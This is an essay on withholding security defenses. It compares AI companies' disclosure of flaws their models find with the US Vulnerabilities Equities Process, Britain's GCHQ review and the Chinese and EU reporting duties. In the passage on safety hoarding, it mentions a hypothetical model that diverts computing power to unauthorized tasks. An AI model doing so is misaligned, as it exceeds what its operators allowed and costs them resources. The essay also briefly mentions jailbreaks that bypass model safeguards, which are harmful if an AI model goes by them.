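# Withholding Defenses Against AI-Enabled Threats: Lessons from Vulnerability Equities

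## What it means to withhold a defense

Withholding a defense means not sharing something that would protect other people, even though the holder could share it. The defense may be a software patch, a filter that stops an AI model from answering dangerous requests, an AI system that finds flaws in code, or a vaccine. Governments have long faced a closely related problem when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software and can either get it fixed or keep it for spying. The United States settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies weigh their "equities", the interests each has in disclosure or secrecy. AI companies now face similar choices because their models find serious flaws in other people's software and can write fixes.

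### A flaw in hospital software

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, October 1, 2026) reported that Google said its new AI model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the flaw exposed sensitive data and that Google did not name the software's maker.

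A company with such a finding can tell the maker, its government, its paying customers, everyone or no one. Telling the maker is the ordinary route, since the maker is usually the only party that can repair the product for all its users. The security company AISLE (2026) took this route with OpenEMR, an open-source medical-records system that more than 100,000 providers use. Its AI analyzer found 38 vulnerabilities there, and the project's maintainers patched them. (AISLE's headline called all 38 critical, though only two carried that rating.)

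The other choices have less predictable results. A government told of the flaw might warn hospitals or keep the flaw for its own intelligence work. If only paying customers were told, they could protect themselves early while every other hospital stayed exposed and unaware. A public announcement would let all hospitals disconnect the software or press for a fix, but it would also alert attackers.

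Telling no one about a flaw is safe only as long as nobody else finds it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Amazon: China-Linked Hackers' AI Agents Exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* that, in November 2026, Amazon said hackers linked to China had used autonomous AI agents to discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program. The case shows that attackers are searching medical software with the same kind of tool as defenders, but one flaw in one program isn't enough to estimate how often attackers find what defenders have already found.

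### Flaws, exploits and defenses

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not want. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, formally defines the term to include bad configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as faulty code. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Some exploits only demonstrate that the flaw is real, and others are used in attacks.

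Strictly defined, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. Journalists often use the word more loosely. Paganini (2026), in *Experts published unpatched Windows zero-day BlueHammer*, applied it to a flaw that a researcher had already reported to Microsoft, because Microsoft had not yet released a patch. The strict sense matters more here because, until the maker learns of the flaw, only the finder decides whether the maker can start work on a patch.

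A defense is anything that prevents, detects or limits an attack or accident, including patches, safeguards, screening tools, vaccines and AI systems that search for flaws. A patch is a change to a product that removes a vulnerability. A safeguard, such as a filter on an AI model's answers, is a defense built into or around the model to stop misuse or unsafe behavior.

Defending against a flaw takes more than knowing about it. By November 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share will rise. But a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is a single machine running that product. After the maker patches the product, a hospital, for example, still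 has to update each of its machines.

Different parties can also hold the two goods, as happened in 2017. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit called EternalBlue, which worked against older versions of Windows. Microsoft learned around January that someone had stolen it, and in March released patches for the versions of Windows it still supported. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect tens of thousands of machines, including computers in British hospitals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities.

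Microsoft also had a stockpile, in its case of patches. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) examined the emergency patches that Microsoft issued for Windows XP and other unsupported versions during the WannaCry outbreak. The patches' metadata gave build dates of February 11 and 13. Organizations with paid "custom support" contracts had apparently received them months earlier, while everyone else got them only after WannaCry was spreading. Microsoft had priced custom support for Britain's National Health Service at $200 per desktop in the first year, $400 in the second and $800 in the third, and the government had canceled the contract after one year. Egypt Independent carried Microsoft's response that custom support is a stopgap measure.

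How much harm the delay did is uncertain. The Register conceded that owners probably could not easily update many of the machines still running Windows XP, such as MRI scanners, and that a free patch in February might have sat unused on them. The case still shows what each holder stood to lose by sharing. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw earlier, its exploit would have stopped working on every updated machine. Microsoft could have given everyone the XP patch in February without making its paying customers any less protected, but it stood to lose revenue and perhaps some of the pressure on customers to upgrade.

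That difference also applies to many other defenses, but not all, because some detection methods weaken once attackers can study them. If a defense works just as well when everyone has it, protecting the holder's own security does not justify withholding it, and the holder needs another reason.

### Coordinated and full disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's product normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the party who can fix it and the public hears after a set time or once a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the center avoids the older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors called it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders said the same of leaving a flaw unpatched. People in the field still disagree about when to publish, in how much detail and to whom.

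When a fix is coordinated, many parties can learn of a flaw before the public does. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) recounts how the startup Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find flaws in the programming language Java and notified Java's owner, Oracle, in October 2026. Calif then worked with government agencies through the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped to coordinate fixes. The public warning came in November with Oracle's patch. Most of the hospitals, banks and airlines that run Java therefore heard after five governments and four of the largest technology companies. Somebody had to choose that order, and it was probably sensible because it gave Oracle time to have a patch ready.

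AI companies have written their own rules for such cases, and the rules differ most on deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target, for reports made from January 1, 2027, of publishing critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. The target falls to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. A maker that is making progress on a fix can get 14 more days. Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable. OpenAI keeps its reports private by default and usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but it reserves the right to go public, or to inform bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, if attackers are using the flaw or the maker does not respond or act.

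The opposite practice is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the details of a flaw as early as possible. Bruce Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007) gives the classic argument for it. Schneier argued that secrecy helps only if hackers cannot find the flaw themselves and the vendor will pay to fix it anyway, and that neither is true. The harm falls mainly on users, so the vendor has little reason to act until publicity makes the flaw a problem for the vendor too. By his account, when researchers first reported flaws privately, companies ignored them, and when researchers later announced flaws without details, companies called them theoretical. Companies released patches only once researchers published the full details. Schneier accepted coordinated disclosure as an improvement on full disclosure, but one that lasts only as long as the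 finder can credibly threaten to publish.

By that standard, Anthropic's dates are a firmer threat than OpenAI's list of circumstances. Full disclosure can alert attackers to a flaw they did not know about, and CERT/CC argues in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that publishing before anyone has worked out a remedy leaves users exposed. Schneier acknowledged this harm but judged that the benefit usually outweighs it. Who is right in a given case depends mainly on how soon an attacker would have found the flaw anyway and whether the maker would have fixed it unprompted, which outsiders rarely know.

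Coordination also needs some trust between the finder and the maker, and it can break down and end in full disclosure. The researcher behind BlueHammer, known as Nightmare-Eclipse, reported the Windows flaw to Microsoft privately, objected to how the company handled it, and published an exploit on April 3, 2026. The legal publication Lawfare reports the researcher's allegation that Microsoft had deleted the account used to submit reports. It warns that researchers who fear legal trouble may stay silent or bypass the vendor. Microsoft later hinted at prosecution, which Katie Moussouris, who pioneered the company's rewards program for reported bugs, called "over the top" in The Next Web's *Microsoft threatens security researcher Nightmare Eclipse*.

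### Who withholds, from whom, and why

Both forms of disclosure assume that the finder wants the flaw fixed. In strategic withholding, the holder gains from other people's lack of protection or fears what they would do with the defense. An intelligence agency keeps a flaw secret from the vendor so that an attack keeps working, which leaves every user without a patch. Microsoft's motive with Windows XP was at least partly financial.

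A company may also withhold a defense to keep a lead over its competitors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *On closed-door AI safety research*, uses the term "safety hoarding" for AI companies that hold back important safety research for commercial gain. It suggests that they may want a reputation as the only safe company, models that are more useful because they are safer, or a head start when regulation tightens. The evidence is thin so far. The post draws partly on conversations with current and former employees and expresses confidence only that companies keep some safety research internal. Ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write up minor results, probably explain most of this. The post also cites a Financial Times report of a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI, a wider category than safety. The best precedent it cites comes from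 the self-driving car industry, where a 2025 study found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

One commenter on the post doubted that the commercial motive for withholding defenses applies to the gravest risks. A customer benefits from a model that makes fewer everyday errors, but a catastrophe would endanger everyone, whichever company they buy from. On this reasoning, a company would hoard a method for preventing catastrophe only if it also prevented ordinary failures. The post's author replied that the two are hard to separate, giving the example of a model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks, which is a warning sign of something worse and also costs the company money.

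The remaining motive for withholding a defense is fear of misuse. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google released the model first to trusted defenders, without its usual cybersecurity restrictions, and promised it to developers, businesses and consumers later. This is staged access, in which selected users get a defensive tool before its wider release.

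| Holder | Kept from | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Maker, and through it the public | Keep an attack usable | The NSA and the flaw behind EternalBlue (The Register) |
| State | Rival state, sometimes an ally | Keep a lead | Hypothetical: a flaw-finding AI system that a state runs only on its own networks |
| Company | Competitor | Keep a lead | Unpublished safety research (*On closed-door AI safety research*) |
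| Company | Members of the public who do not pay | Earn money | The Windows XP patch, February to May 2017 (The Register) |
| Company | Public, including possible attackers | Prevent misuse | Early access to Gemini 4 Argon (Zorz) |

A company may limit a powerful tool to chosen customers both to prevent misuse and to make money, and an outsider will struggle to tell which reason was the deciding one.

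### What strategic withholding is not

A short delay while the maker prepares a patch is part of delivering the defense, because the party who can fix the flaw already knows about it and the secrecy ends on a set date or when the patch is released. Anthropic also waits about 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which gives users time to install the fix. Users have the defense during that month and lack only the instructions for an attack. The delay of the Windows XP patch does not qualify as part of delivery, because the patch was finished in February and no date was set for giving it to people without a contract.

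Secrecy can also be justified because the information is dangerous. *On closed-door AI safety research* sets aside successful jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards, because publishing them could help people misuse models. Someone who keeps a jailbreak secret is withholding a means of attack. Tools like Gemini 4 Argon are harder cases because both attackers and defenders can use them to find flaws. The holder may have a good reason to restrict such a tool, but hospitals without access still go without a defense.

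Failing to apply safeguards to one's own product is also different from withholding a defense. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. That decision concerns how carefully Anthropic handles its own models, and it takes no defense away from anyone else. A company could protect its own model with every safeguard it has and still refuse to tell a competitor how any of them works. Rules on product safety would address carelessness with a company's own models but not this refusal to share.

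### The question

Even if Google told the maker about the hospital flaw the same day, that would not settle which defenses a holder owes, to whom, how soon, or who decides. Hospitals have a strong claim to the patch, but their claim to the model that found the flaw is much less clear. Competing AI companies might also have claims. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called on model developers to tell each other about significant risks and the measures against them. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators have privately pressed for the findings of Anthropic's Mythos model to be shared more widely than with the partners in its Project Glasswing program. Thirty days may be too slow for a flaw that attackers could find next week and too fast for a hospital with hundreds of machines to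 update. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own disclosure policies and left themselves room to depart from them, whereas a US intelligence agency has to put its case to other agencies with different interests.

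## How governments decide whether to disclose a software flaw

In the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), ten departments and agencies try to agree on whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, and vote if they cannot. Britain runs a similar review inside its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. China and the European Union have a different kind of rule, which requires software makers to report flaws to the authorities.

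### Why one government both uses and fixes flaws

Exploiting a software flaw conflicts with fixing it because friends and enemies use the same software. A ministry in a hostile state and a hospital in Ohio may run the same version of Windows, and a patch that protects the hospital also protects the ministry. The more widely the software is used, the more valuable a flaw in it is to an intelligence agency and the more dangerous it is to leave unpatched.

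The NSA has this conflict within it, since one part collects foreign communications and another secures government systems. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. It adds that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

As President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Daniel had earlier set out the official case for keeping some flaws secret. In *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House blog, Daniel (2014) wrote that by disclosing a flaw, the government can lose intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, as well as the chance to discover worse flaws that hackers are already using. He accepted that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected and would not serve national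 security, but he did not think this justified giving up the tool altogether. Rob Joyce, his successor under President Trump, made a similar case in 2017. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes Joyce on the need to act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

Daniel's post gave no example of an attack that a retained flaw had prevented. That is understandable for a secret program, but outsiders have to take the benefit of retention on trust. Security professionals interviewed in SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* (2018) disagreed about how large that benefit is. Tom Kellermann of the security company Carbon Black thought governments would keep zero-days because future armed conflict will take place partly in cyberspace. Nathan Wenzler of the consultancy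 Moss Adams argued that fixing software used by billions of people would protect citizens far more thoroughly. Chris Morales of the security company Vectra pointed out that most successful intrusions rely on tricking a person, and that attackers save zero-days for their most critical needs. If Morales is right, an agency can often get in without a zero-day, and the case for retention is strong only for the few targets where it can't.

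### From a secret policy to a public charter

Officials developed the VEP in 2008 and 2009 and wrote a classified charter for it in 2010. For several years, agencies mostly did not follow the process. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (2025), Daniel recalled that only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it knew of. He explained that the NSA followed the policy internally but did not bring cases to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, which had no robust process for involving the other agencies.

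The public learned of the VEP because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a code library that websites use to encrypt traffic. Researchers found the flaw in 2014, but it had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied this, saying that the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did and would have disclosed such a severe flaw if they had known about it earlier. To support the denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". It did not mention that agencies had failed to follow that process from 2010 to 2013.

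Daniel's post appeared on April 28, 2014, and announced that the White House had "re-invigorated" the policy that spring. He listed nine things he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw:

- how much core internet infrastructure, other critical systems, the economy and national security systems depend on the vulnerable product
- whether the flaw poses a significant risk if nobody patches it
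- how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it
- how likely the government would be to notice someone else using it
- how badly the government needs the intelligence
- whether it could get that intelligence another way
- whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it
- how likely someone else is to discover it
- whether anyone can patch the flaw or otherwise reduce the danger

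The questions on the list are not weighted, and Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", so two officials could agree on every answer and still disagree about what to do with the flaw. But to answer them, an agency has to explain why it needs this particular flaw and for how long. The question about brief use is important because it presents retention as temporary.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the underlying document, and in 2016 the government released a redacted version. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody seemed to represent the public. The board had to produce an annual report but did not have to share it with Congress or the public.

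The Trump administration published the current charter on November 15, 2017, amid growing concern about hoarded exploits after EternalBlue and other hacking tools leaked (The Washington Times, 2017). The new charter put the National Security Council in charge of the process. The 2010 version had emphasized the government's interests, whereas the 2017 version's stated priority is the public's interest and the security of critical systems, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

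### How the review works

The VEP covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. They may come from government staff, contractors or foreign partners, although some important exemptions apply. An agency that finds a flaw submits a description of it and the affected products, and recommends releasing or restricting the information. The NSA, as executive secretariat, receives and circulates submissions and keeps the records.

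| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw with a recommendation | Agency that found it | As soon as possible |
| Notify all participants | NSA, as secretariat | 1 working day |
| Declare an interest, and agree or object | Each agency | 5 working days |
| Look for agreement after an objection | Objecting agency, submitting agency and secretariat | 7 working days |
| Reach consensus or vote | Equities Review Board | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
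| Contest the result | Any agency with an equity | After the vote |
| Tell the maker, if the decision is to disclose | Submitting agency or one it delegates to | Preferably 7 working days |
| Reconsider a retained flaw | Equities Review Board | Every year |

The Equities Review Board has ten standing members: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. Defense brings the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and Justice brings the FBI. Several members want to use flaws, while Treasury, Energy and Commerce mostly speak for banks, power companies and other businesses that suffer when attackers find the flaws. The health department is not a standing member. Like other agencies, it can join a discussion if it shows an interest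 in the flaw, but someone has to realize that hospitals are affected and invite it.

If no agency objects, the maker should learn of the flaw within about 13 working days of the submission. If one does, the agencies have seven working days to seek agreement and may then wait up to a month for the board to meet, so the maker might hear after about eight weeks even without an appeal. The board's vote is final unless an agency contests it, in which case the dispute goes to the National Security Council.

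The board decides faster when attackers are using a flaw it has retained. According to Zero Day, an agency that learns of such use by criminals or a hostile state must notify the secretariat, and the members then have one working day to decide whether to disclose the flaw. This protects users only if the government notices the attack, which is why Daniel asked how likely it was to notice. Zero-day attacks are hard to detect because defenders don't yet know what to look for.

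After a decision to disclose, the agency that tells the maker about the flaw should follow up so that the board can judge whether the maker's response is good enough. If the maker refuses to act or moves too slowly for the risk, the government can take other steps to protect users.

### What the agencies weigh

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups. The table applies them to a flaw in hospital software like the one Google's model found.

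| Group | Main questions | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | How many people rely on the product? How likely is an attacker to find the flaw, and how much harm could follow? Will the maker produce a patch, and will users install it? | Wide use and sensitive data favor disclosure. Slow updating weakens the benefit. |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | How useful is the flaw against important targets? Is there another way in? Would disclosure expose sources or methods? | The value depends on whether a target's records or network can be reached through the software. |
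| Commercial | What would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out? | Makers of medical software might stop cooperating with the government. |
| International | What would happen to its relations with other countries? | Allies whose hospitals run the product might object. |

One of the defensive questions favors secrecy, because a patch can also help attackers. They can compare the patched program with the old version, work out what changed, and attack machines that haven't been updated. The agencies therefore have to ask whether enough users will update to outweigh that help. If a product's owners never update it, disclosure could do more harm than good, at least for a while. This argument is strongest for old equipment and weak for products that update automatically.

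The commercial and international questions are narrower than their names suggest. They deal with the damage to the government's relationships if others learn what it knew. The losses an attack causes a hospital, whether American or foreign, have to be considered under the charter's defensive questions, and those about who will install a patch concern mainly American systems and users. A foreign hospital's best advocate on the board is probably the State Department, which also has many other requests to make of its allies and to answer from them.

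The charter calls for methods that are as rational and objective as possible and that consider how widely a product is used, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. She said Microsoft might know how many direct customers use a piece of code, but it has trouble finding out how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. She asked how the government could estimate the risk if the makers find it hard. Officials can reasonably reply that they must decide anyway, and that a rough estimate is better than none. But the agency that wants to keep a flaw usually knows what it hopes to gain, while the users at risk are scattered across products that nobody has counted. The board is therefore likely to lean toward retention unless it deliberately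 corrects for this uncertainty.

### Options between disclosure and secrecy

The board also has options between telling the maker and telling nobody. It can limit how agencies use a flaw, inform US and allied government bodies in secret, or, without revealing the flaw, give selected organizations advice or tools that reduce the danger. It can also inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain but which presumably covers tips that hide the government's role.

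Mitigation information is the part of the VEP closest to sharing defenses. Suppose the NSA holds a flaw in an old file-sharing feature that most hospitals no longer need. Officials could advise hospitals to switch the feature off as good practice, or give network operators a filter that blocks the relevant traffic. Hospitals that followed the advice would be safe from that attack. The software's maker would still not know about the flaw, and the NSA could keep using it against targets that had left the feature on.

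Such advice cannot always replace a patch, because some flaws lie in functions that users cannot turn off. Advice without a reason is also easy to ignore. A hospital's technicians receive a great deal of advice and may put off an unexplained change until the next quarter. But if officials stress that the change is urgent, they give experts a strong hint about where to look for the flaw.

The government also has a reason to restrict who gets the advice, because the advice blocks American hackers as well as foreign ones. Once a target follows it, the government can no longer use the flaw against that target. Officials would start with federal networks, military contractors and perhaps close allies, whose computers they do not want to attack. Small hospitals and ordinary users abroad would get the advice last or not at all. The government would then be deciding who may have a working defense,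 even though the board had been asked only about a flaw.

If the board decides to retain a flaw, it should therefore still decide whom it can protect in the meantime. It may be able to protect many people if the mitigation is simple and the intended targets are few. It is unknown how often the board has used this option, because the public count covers only disclosures to makers or to the public. A flaw that led to confidential advice for power companies, for example, would not be counted.

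### What the results show

For years, the government said it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws that went through review but did not say how many that was. The first count became public in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page document his office had received from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to that document, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had reviewed in earlier years and was reconsidering.

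Neither figure shows how many flaws the government kept. The board retained about three new flaws if the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of that year's new submissions, but 29 if they were half. The ten older flaws make the figures harder to interpret, because a flaw that the government uses for five years and then reports to the maker still counts as disclosed. A government could therefore reach a 90 percent rate by almost always telling the maker at once, or by telling the maker only when it has finished with the flaw.

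The severity of flaws matters as much as their number. An agency loses more by disclosing a flaw that gives access to millions of phones than by disclosing one in an obscure product, so the flaws it retains are probably more powerful on average than those it discloses. One retained flaw in a widely used operating system could put more people at risk than all 39 disclosures protected.

Healey tried to estimate the missing number from interviews, public documents and budgets. He told the Defcon hacker conference that the NSA probably held only dozens of flaws (Fortune, 2016), though he had expected hundreds. His estimate is old, and he could not inspect the stockpile, but it is compatible with a high disclosure rate because zero-days can stay usable for years (seven or more in one collection that RAND studied in 2017). If each flaw lasted seven years, an agency that kept only five new ones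 a year would build up a stock of about 35.

The ten reconsidered flaws show that the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome, which is a point in the government's favor. But Moussouris reasoned that the members must have decided in every earlier review that the risk had not risen enough to stop using the flaws. ODNI did not say how long the agencies had held them or why the board changed its mind. If the reason was that other attackers had started using them, saying so would have helped the public learn how often others find the same flaws as the government.

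The document also doesn't show how much safer the disclosures made users. ODNI wrote that the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched was "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This seems to conflict with the charter, under which the agency that discloses a flaw should follow up on the maker's response, though the agencies may follow up case by case without adding up the results. Even so, the government ought to know how often makers fix disclosed flaws, because it decides whether to retain a flaw partly by judging whether the maker will fix it.

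Congress required a public count for each year since 2018, including the number patched. As of early 2025, ODNI had released only the 2023 document, and no later year's count appears to be public.

The count is also far smaller than the roughly 5,000 flaws that Anthropic alone has reported to open-source projects. Most of those would interest an intelligence agency much less than the flaws in the VEP, but a board that meets monthly and argues over individual cases could not handle even 50 a week. Healey and Daniel now argue that the US process must change because people are finding so many flaws with AI.

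### Exemptions, the NSA's role and outside scrutiny

An agency need not submit a flaw to the board for review if it bought the flaw under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. As a safeguard, agencies must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. Congress's intelligence committees also receive that number in a classified report. A practical argument for the exemption is that sellers and partners would offer fewer flaws if they expected the government to disclose them.

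The exemption for purchases, however, is hard to defend on grounds of risk. According to Zero Day, sellers need a nondisclosure agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The flaws that escape review therefore include those that several buyers are most likely to have already. On Daniel's list, the chance that someone else will find a flaw is a reason to disclose it, and others can buy these flaws without having to find them. Reporting the number of such flaws does not protect the people who use the products.

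SecurityWeek reported that the American and British processes each exempt flaws received from the other country. As a result, when GCHQ finds a flaw and passes it to the NSA, the American departments that speak for banks and power companies get no vote on it, though it can still go through the British review.

Critics also often object to the NSA's double role, because the agency finds and uses flaws and also runs the secretariat. Formally, the secretariat only administers the process, while the board votes and the National Security Council oversees it. The NSA does not always argue for secrecy either, and Healey and Daniel describe NSA hackers who wanted to disclose dangerous flaws. The agency's main advantage is probably its knowledge of the flaws it submits. The submitting agency writes the description, makes the first recommendation and can bring in experts to argue for it. The Commerce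 Department can vote against the NSA, but it will struggle to dispute the NSA's estimate of how hard a flaw is to find.

The process also has little basis in law. Congress has legislated only the reporting requirements, so a president can rewrite the rest, though the administration must notify the intelligence committees of changes. Officials have defended judging each case on its merits, and a statute that dictated when to disclose would probably get some cases badly wrong. But a statute could specify who decides without dictating the decision. Healey told Zero Day that the VEP was one of the few places where the White House could "set the dial" between defense and offense, and that he could easily imagine a future default of keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. The Trump administration had promised more offensive operations, which would increase the demand for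 flaws.

Outside scrutiny is even weaker. Under the 2017 charter, an annual report went to the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who might pass it to Congress. The administration abolished the coordinator's post within about a year. The intelligence committees now receive a classified report by law, but Wyden's office told Zero Day that this was not enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often agencies that use flaws outvote those that defend against them, or how many cases end in an appeal.

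Officials reply with Daniel's warning that too much openness can make it impossible to collect intelligence. That is a good reason to hide the details of a flaw an agency is using, but a much weaker reason to hide totals, since a foreign spy who learned that the board kept 12 flaws last year would not know which 12, or in which products. The VEP's early history is the best argument for giving someone outside the process access to it. For three years agencies did not follow the charter as written, and the people it was meant to protect could not know this because the charter was secret.

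### The British equities process

Britain published its own process on November 29, 2018. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds, because it sometimes judges that keeping one secret serves national security better. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organizations defend themselves, said the default was to tell the software's maker. The test for an exception is whether keeping the flaw secret has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent watchdog led by a senior judge.

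In Britain, up to three bodies consider whether to disclose a flaw, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*: a technical panel, the GCHQ Equity Board and an oversight committee. The NCSC's chief executive makes the final decision, but can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and the foreign secretary. These bodies review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

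This gives the final decision to an official whose job is defense, whereas in the United States the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and its chief executive at the time was also a GCHQ director, so the difference is smaller than it looks. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but criticized the choice of decision-makers, who seemed to come almost exclusively from intelligence. It also noted that the process did not specify which other departments might join the Equity Board. The group wanted seats for industry and nongovernmental organizations.

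Levy responded to the complaint about the NCSC's position in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He argued that the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws even if the NCSC were separate from them, and that the NCSC would then be much less likely to see those flaws or have a say in what happened to them. He called disclosing everything "naïve". His point about access is persuasive, and it applies to the NSA as well. It explains why defenders need to take part in disclosure decisions, but not why almost everyone else should be excluded.

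Britain's clearest advantage is that an inspector, IPCO, checks its process. IPCO began doing so at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations gave the oversight a legal basis from December 8, 2022. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes a process in which GCHQ applies objective criteria to each flaw, and the inspectors found that decisions about individual flaws were careful and based on evidence. But IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the aggregate risk of those decisions over time. It also recommended that decisions refer to the NCSC's own assessments of cyber risk where relevant, and asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could oversee the process better. These first findings were more substantial than SecurityWeek had expected in 2018, when it doubted that the oversight would achieve much because the law forbids the commissioner to jeopardize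 an intelligence operation.

A board that reviews one flaw at a time can easily miss the combined risk. Suppose an agency holds 30 flaws, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding each one within the year. Each decision to keep a flaw secret looks safe, but if the chances are independent, the probability that an attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. The American board decides case by case, and its published rules set no limit on the total.

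Tight funding may limit how thoroughly IPCO can keep checking the equities process. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists oversight of the process among the duties the commissioner has taken on since 2017 without additional funding. The Home Secretary gave the office £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

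### Reporting duties in China and the European Union

The American and British processes cover flaws that the state finds and may pass to a maker. China also requires makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry soon after learning of them, whether or not anyone is using them in attacks. A government can use such reports to warn the public and press makers for patches. But it also regularly learns of flaws before patches exist, and it could pass some of them to its own hackers. China has not published a process like the VEP that shows how it chooses between these uses. Western governments also keep some flaws secret, so they can hardly object to the practice in principle, but neither the VEP nor the British process obliges a company to hand over flaws in its own products.

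The European Union's duty is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available, or within a month for a severe incident.

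Limiting the reporting duty to exploited flaws reduces the danger of telling governments. At least one attacker already has the flaw, so a leak from the authorities would do less additional harm than a leak about an unused one. Users also have more to gain from a quick warning. The rule may cause trouble for Western intelligence agencies, because makers often cannot tell who is behind an intrusion and will probably report some flaws that a friendly government was using.

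The Act does not require European governments to disclose the flaws that their own agencies find. It does let officials decide when to pass on makers' reports, since a report about an unpatched flaw could help attackers if it spread too widely. Makers file these reports through a single platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Commission adopted a regulation in December 2025 specifying when authorities may delay passing a report on. During such a delay, some officials know that attackers are using a flaw while their counterparts elsewhere in Europe, who also have hospitals to protect, do not.

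## How long a secret flaw or defense stays exclusive

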